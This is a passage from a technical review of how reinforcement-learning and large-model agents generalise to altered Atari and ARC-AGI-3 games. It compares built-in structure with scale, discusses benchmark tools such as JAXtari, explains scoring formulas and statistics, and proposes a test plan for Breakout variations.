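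These results are good evidence that an AI system can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it. They don't test exactly what the Atari studies tested, because the models hadn't first spent months mastering one version of each game. The games also wait for the player to move, so a model can reason at length before every action. That wouldn't work in Breakout, where the ball keeps moving. Astra's better run cost about $19,000.

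### Building structure in or relying on scale

The best argument for relying on scale is that designers who build structure into an agent have to guess what will matter. The Schema Network's labels covered only one size of paddle. OCCAM's masks removed the banks of the river that the player had to follow, and ORBiT can't represent object types its designers didn't list. CoinRun's larger network had no built-in list of objects and solved 98% of new levels. Astra received neither objects nor rules, but ARC Prize observed that it wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning with them. If a large model can produce a symbolic world model when it needs one, designers may not have to provide one.

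However, varied training takes a lot of computation and never covers every possible change. An agent that knows a ball bounces off solid surfaces doesn't need to practise with thousands of different walls. The Schema Network learned its rules from 100,000 frames and played well when a wall appeared, while the CoinRun agents trained for 256 million steps. The comparison favours the Schema Network, though, because it didn't have to identify objects itself and played a simpler game.

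Structure also helped large models before Astra. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a harness called Schema, which makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything it has seen so far, and use it to plan. This is very close to what the Schema Network and PoE-World do, except that the model also has to identify the objects. On ARC-AGI-3's public games, the harness raised the model's score from 13.33% to 95.35%. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, which must account for some of the gain but probably not most.

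The competition entries support the same conclusion. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests its guesses about a game with short runs of actions and records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It never trains on the test games, yet it scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model and a single graphics card. Frieder credits the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any one component.

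Explicit rules and planning therefore seem useful even to very large models, but it has become less clear that people need to build them in. Astra came close to a perfect score with a harness that only preserved its reasoning. It may still have learned to write rules largely from people, since general-purpose models learn from human-written programs and descriptions of games. An Atari agent playing Breakout learns only from points, so Astra's success doesn't show that reward alone would teach such an agent the same skill.

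None of these experiments compares an ordinary image network with an object-based planner on the same altered games after the same varied training. Without that comparison, we can't say how much built-in structure still helps once an agent has seen enough variety.

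## How should a claimed fix be tested?

Even in a direct comparison between an image network and an object-based planner, the choice of game variations, comparison agents or scoring formula can make a failure look like a success.

### Choosing the variations

A team should choose its game variations before training and publish the results on all of them. Otherwise it can try thirty and report only the ten on which its agent does well, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. For each variation, the team should write down what changes, whether the best actions also change, and whether the game should become easier or harder.

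Researchers should report results for changes to appearance, layout, dynamics and reward in separate columns. Suppose a test has eight recoloured versions of a game and two with new rules. An agent that ignores colour but fails completely under new rules keeps 80% of its score on average. If readers see only that average, they may think the agent can handle rule changes.

Designers can still tune an agent to a published list of variations over several projects. Blüml and colleagues warn that this could happen with *HackAtari* as it becomes popular. Someone outside the team should therefore write a few more variations and test the agent on them once, after the designers have stopped changing it. If the designers revise the agent in response to the results, they need new hidden variations for the next test.

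### Atari games with editable rules

*HackAtari* can only overwrite numbers in the console's memory, which made new variations difficult to write. For JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library that compiles code to run on graphics processors. Testers can change a game's rules, constants or pictures before compiling it, or adjust its state after every step. Kangaroo, for example, has versions with mirrored ladders, a fourth ladder or a penalty for punching monkeys. Many other games, including Amidar and Asterix, have no modifications yet.

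JAXtari is also fast, because thousands of copies of a game can run at once on one graphics processor. The 15 games in the main test ran at at least a million steps a second, while the fastest version of the original emulator reached 360,000. Training PPO for 100 million steps took 32 minutes on average from pixels and 8 minutes from lists of objects.

To check JAXtari's copies of the games, one language model wrote a specification of each game from its manuals and a second compared the copy's code with it. People then played the copy alongside the original. These checks flagged a rule in Frostbite that lets the player reverse an ice floe without penalty once the igloo is complete, but the original has the same rule. PPO also learned at a similar rate on both versions. However, a policy trained on the original game doesn't transfer directly to the copy because of small differences in implementation,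 so testers have to train their agents in JAXtari first.

In the main test, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on each of the 15 games for 10 million steps, with three runs per game, and then tested it on the modified versions. Scores fell on most modifications. On several games, the agent failed even when the change only simplified the game or gave the same objects new pictures. The team may have exaggerated the failures by turning off the random repetition of actions and having the agents always take their most probable action. An agent that never varies its choice can repeat a failing move indefinitely, as Keshari suggested for the Miner agent. Testing all the modifications took only two hours of processor time, compared with 180 for the main training runs, so saving computing time is a poor reason to test just a few.

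Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications aren't meaningful tests of generalisation because they change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy. In Seaquest, a good player's skills remain useful when oxygen is unlimited, but a version that penalises shooting makes the trained policy wrong, and an agent can't learn about the penalty until it has shot something. They recommend reporting such cases separately. Their own summary pools all the modifications, though they also show the result for each one.

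### Making the comparison fair

Every method should receive the same object information in the same form. In the 2017 comparison, the Schema Network received a description of each object's surroundings while A3C received image layers, so the results don't show how much the learned rules added. Two lists of the same objects can also differ in usefulness, as ORBiT's results with relative coordinates showed.

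The team should then remove one component at a time. If it replaces the rules and the planner together and the score halves, it can't tell which of them mattered.

An agent that reads object positions from the game's memory may appear to cope with a paddle recolored red, even if a learned detector would miss it. To check this, the team should train the detector only on the original game, then run it on images from the altered game. An agent that scores 300 with perfect positions and 20 with the learned detector has a vision problem, even if its rules are right. Adding errors of known size to the perfect positions, such as shifting them by three pixels, can show how much accuracy the agent needs.

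Three reference scores help with interpretation:

- **Random play** shows how many points a player can get without any skill.
- **An agent trained on the variation** shows that an agent can learn the altered version, and gives a score to aim for.
- **People** show whether a player can cope without millions of frames of practice. A second group should play the original game twice, to measure the effect of practice.

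### What the formulas measure

Suppose an agent wins ordinary Pong by 20 points and ties on an altered version, for scores of 20 and 0. Random play scores about −20.6 on both versions, the lowest possible score is −21, and the published expert score is 14.6. In the table, "lead" means the agent's score minus the random-play score on the same version.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw change | altered − original | −20 points |
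| Simple ratio | altered ÷ original | 0% |
| Performance change | (altered lead − original lead) ÷ size of original lead | −49% |
| Retained performance | (altered − minimum) ÷ (original − minimum) | 21 ÷ 41 = 51% |
| Human-normalised score | (agent − random) ÷ (human − random) | 1.15 falls to 0.59 |

The simple ratio gives 0% only because a draw in Pong scores 0. The agent still wins as many points as its opponent, which random play almost never does. When scores are negative, the ratio can make a worse result look like an improvement. In Tennis, the pixel agent tested by Derstroff and colleagues went from −6 to −8 when the picture moved, and −8 ÷ −6 is 133%.

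Retained performance avoids this but gives the agent credit for points that random play would also earn. Performance change subtracts those points, but it becomes unstable when the agent barely beat random play in the original game. In the 2025 study, PPO's Bowling score rose from 67 in the original version to 80 in the modified one, while random play's rose from 63.1 to 90.4. PPO retained 119% of its score, but its performance change was −369% because its original lead was only 3.9 points. The human-normalised score usually uses human and random scores from the original version, so it doesn't account for a change in difficulty.

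An easier variation can raise every score and hide a failure. In Asterix, i-DQN's score rose from 4,017 to 6,269 when the player became Obelix. By simple ratio that is 156%, and the human-normalised score rose from 2.5 to 4.0. Subtracting random play, which rose from 219 to 2,063, cuts the gain to 11%, but it is still a gain. People, however, went from 1,358 to 20,384. A further measure compares the agent with another player on the same version:

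share of reference = (agent − random) ÷ (reference − random)

Relative to human players, i-DQN's score fell from 334% on the original game to 23% on the version with Obelix. Practice may explain part of the human players' improvement, so it would also help to compare i-DQN with an agent trained on the altered version.

### Averages, seeds and confidence intervals

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of a lucky run. In Kangaroo, Derstroff and colleagues' transformer with absolute coordinates averaged 4,946 points against ORBiT's 3,526, but one of the transformer's five runs scored 12,680. By interquartile mean, ORBiT was slightly ahead, 3,727 to 3,435. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that the interquartile mean also needs fewer runs than the median to give a precise estimate.

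An interquartile mean can also hide failures, as ORBiT's did in Ms. Pac-Man, so testers should publish the result for every variation alongside it. If some games have more variations than others, averaging within each game first keeps those games from dominating the overall score. Blüml and colleagues did this for their overall human-normalised scores.

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, including the network's initial weights. Two agents trained in the same way from different seeds can end up with very different policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Playing more games with the same trained agent doesn't solve the problem. If five agents' scores have a standard deviation, s, of 20 points, the standard error of their average is

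s ÷ √n = 20 ÷ √5 = 8.9

Suppose five agents each play ten games, and all the variation comes from differences between agents, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the mean is then 20 ÷ √5 = 8.9. Treating the 50 games as independent would give 20 ÷ √50 = 2.8, which is less than a third of the correct value.

A bootstrap confidence interval avoids assuming that scores follow a bell curve. For each game, a program draws as many runs as there were originally, allowing repeats, and then calculates the interquartile mean across all the games. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these means. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends this method for most comparisons but notes that it generally needs more data to give a narrow interval. With three runs per game, each game has only ten possible combinations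 to draw, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* found that the resulting intervals are too narrow. JAXtari's tests and Blüml and colleagues' tests of PPO agents both used three runs per game.

### Why did one pixel agent lose only 7%?

A PPO agent that learned from pixels lost most of its score on many altered games in a 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues. A similar agent lost only 7% in a 2026 study by Derstroff and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 study.

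Part of the difference comes from how the loss is measured. The 7% loss is based on an interquartile mean of retained performance over ten games, which leaves out the two games where the agent did worst. Calculated from the average scores, the agent kept 12% of its performance in Ms. Pac-Man, 16% in Frostbite and at least 85% in each of the other eight games. The ordinary mean over all ten is 82%, a loss of 18%. But the measure doesn't explain most of the gap. Applying the 2026 method to PPO's 32 altered scores from 2025 gives an interquartile mean of about 39%, a loss of 61%.

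The choice of variations matters more. Only four appear in both studies:

| Variation | PPO in 2025 | Retained | PPO in 2026 | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, enemies become pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 125% | 578 → 591 | 102% |
| Boxing, boxers swap places | 99 → 57 | 79% | 92 → 91 | 99% |
| Frostbite, easier layout | 301 → 9 | 3% | 285 → 46 | 16% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 7,225 → 326 | 5% | 3,907 → 466 | 12% |

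The studies broadly agree on three of the four. The 2026 test also left out some of the changes that had done the most damage, such as recolouring the player in Breakout and Boxing. In Kangaroo, it moved the player's starting position, whereas the 2025 test removed the dangers that PPO had been earning points from. The 2026 agent wasn't robust in general either, since it lost 88% when the whole picture shifted.

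The 2025 agents also trained for longer, 200 million frames against 40 million for the 2026 agents, which may have left the later agents less specialised. The later agents were weaker, scoring 205 in ordinary Breakout compared with the earlier agents' 391. But short training doesn't reliably prevent failure. The pixel agents in the OCCAM experiments also trained for 40 million frames and still failed in Freeway with stopped cars and against Pong's lazy opponent. The networks may have differed as well. According to the main text of the 2025 paper, its PPO agents used DQN's image network, but the appendix describes a network like IMPALA's.

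The Boxing result and a Pong result remain unexplained. In Pong, the 2026 pixel agent scored 17 both with and without the edit meant to hide the opponent, although the SCoBots researchers had found that hiding the opponent made trained agents miss the ball. The later agent may never have learned to rely on the opponent, or the edit may have removed the opponent from the list of objects but not from the picture. The team could check the second possibility by looking at the frames the agent received. To separate the effect of training length from the effect of the choice of variations, researchers could train the same network for 40 million and 200 million frames and test both agents on all 38 variations from the two studies.

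### A test plan for Breakout

Suppose a team has built a new agent that learns schemas from a list of objects and plans with them. The team wants to know whether it copes with changes to Breakout better than other agents do, and why. JAXtari has eight Breakout modifications, which cover colours, paddle size, ball speed, drift and gravity. None changes the layout or the rewards, so the team has to write those versions itself. Before training begins, it settles on this list:

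| Kind of change | Variation | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Red paddle and ball | A detector or policy that depends on colour |
| Layout | Paddle raised four pixels | Rules tied to screen positions |
| Layout | Wall in the middle | A policy that can't plan new shots |
| Dynamics | Ball drifts to the right | Predictions that don't adapt |
| Dynamics | Left wall swallows the ball | Failure to discover a changed rule |
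| Reward | One colour of brick costs a point | Pursuit of the old goal |
| Hidden | Two versions written by an outsider | Tuning to the known list |

The team then trains five agents on ordinary Breakout. All five must play it well before the test starts, or a low score on a variation will be weak evidence of poor generalisation.

| Agent | Input | What it learns | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
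| Full agent | Object list | Schemas | Plans during play |
| Neural model | Same list | A network that predicts the next state | Same planner |
| No planning | Same list | Schemas, and a policy trained on games they simulate | Follows the policy |
| Object PPO | Same list | A policy | Follows the policy |
| Pixel PPO | Images | A policy | Follows the policy |

Comparing the full agent with the neural model tests how much schemas help, and comparing the full agent with the third agent tests how much planning during play helps. Comparing the two PPO agents tests how much the object list helps. The first four agents play every variation twice, once with perfect object positions and once with positions from a detector trained only on ordinary Breakout.

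#### The rule the agent has to discover

In ordinary Breakout, the ball bounces off both side walls. In the altered version, the left wall looks the same and the agent gets no warning, but a ball that touches that wall disappears and the player loses a life.

Under the new rule, the agent loses a life when the ball hits the left wall, so different shots are safe. Suppose the field is 160 pixels wide, the bricks are 100 pixels above the paddle, and the ball moves one pixel sideways for each pixel it rises or falls. From column 80, a shot to the right bounces off the right wall, hits a brick and comes down in column 40. A shot to the left reaches the left wall after 80 steps and loses a life. The agent can't know the rule in advance, so the team doesn't count the first ball lost at the left wall, only later ones.

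Three versions of the full agent play the game. One can revise its schemas during play, one has frozen schemas, and one starts with the correct new rule. The third version shows how many losses good planning can't avoid. Suppose it loses an average of 0.5 balls a game at the left wall, the frozen version loses 4, and the learning version loses 1.5. The learning version apparently discovered the rule after one mistake. If the version that knows the rule also loses 4, either the planner is at fault or the game has become too hard.

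The team should also read the revised schemas. An agent that concludes that both side walls absorb the ball will avoid safe shots off the right wall. It may also fail to learn that the left wall now absorbs the ball if it keeps all its old records of that wall.

Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot generalisation allows an agent to learn within a game. The team must therefore return the agent to its trained state before each new game, or results from later games will reflect practice on earlier ones. The team can then fine-tune both PPO agents separately and count how many frames they need before they stop losing balls at the wall.

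#### Deciding what would count as success

The team trains each agent from ten seeds and has every trained agent play 30 games of each version. At JAXtari's average speeds, training the two PPO agents for 100 million steps per seed would take about seven hours on one graphics processor. The planning agents would probably take longer because planning is harder to run in parallel.

Comparing the full agent with four others on eight variations gives 32 comparisons. If there were no real differences, one or two would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that gives a threshold of about 0.16%. The team could also name one main comparison in advance, such as the full agent against object PPO with the wall in the middle, and treat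 the rest as exploratory.

The team should also decide beforehand which results would count against its design. If object PPO does as well as the full agent on both layout changes, schemas and planning have added nothing there. If the neural model matches the full agent everywhere, including after the left wall changes, the team can attribute the success to planning with a learned model, but not to schemas in particular.
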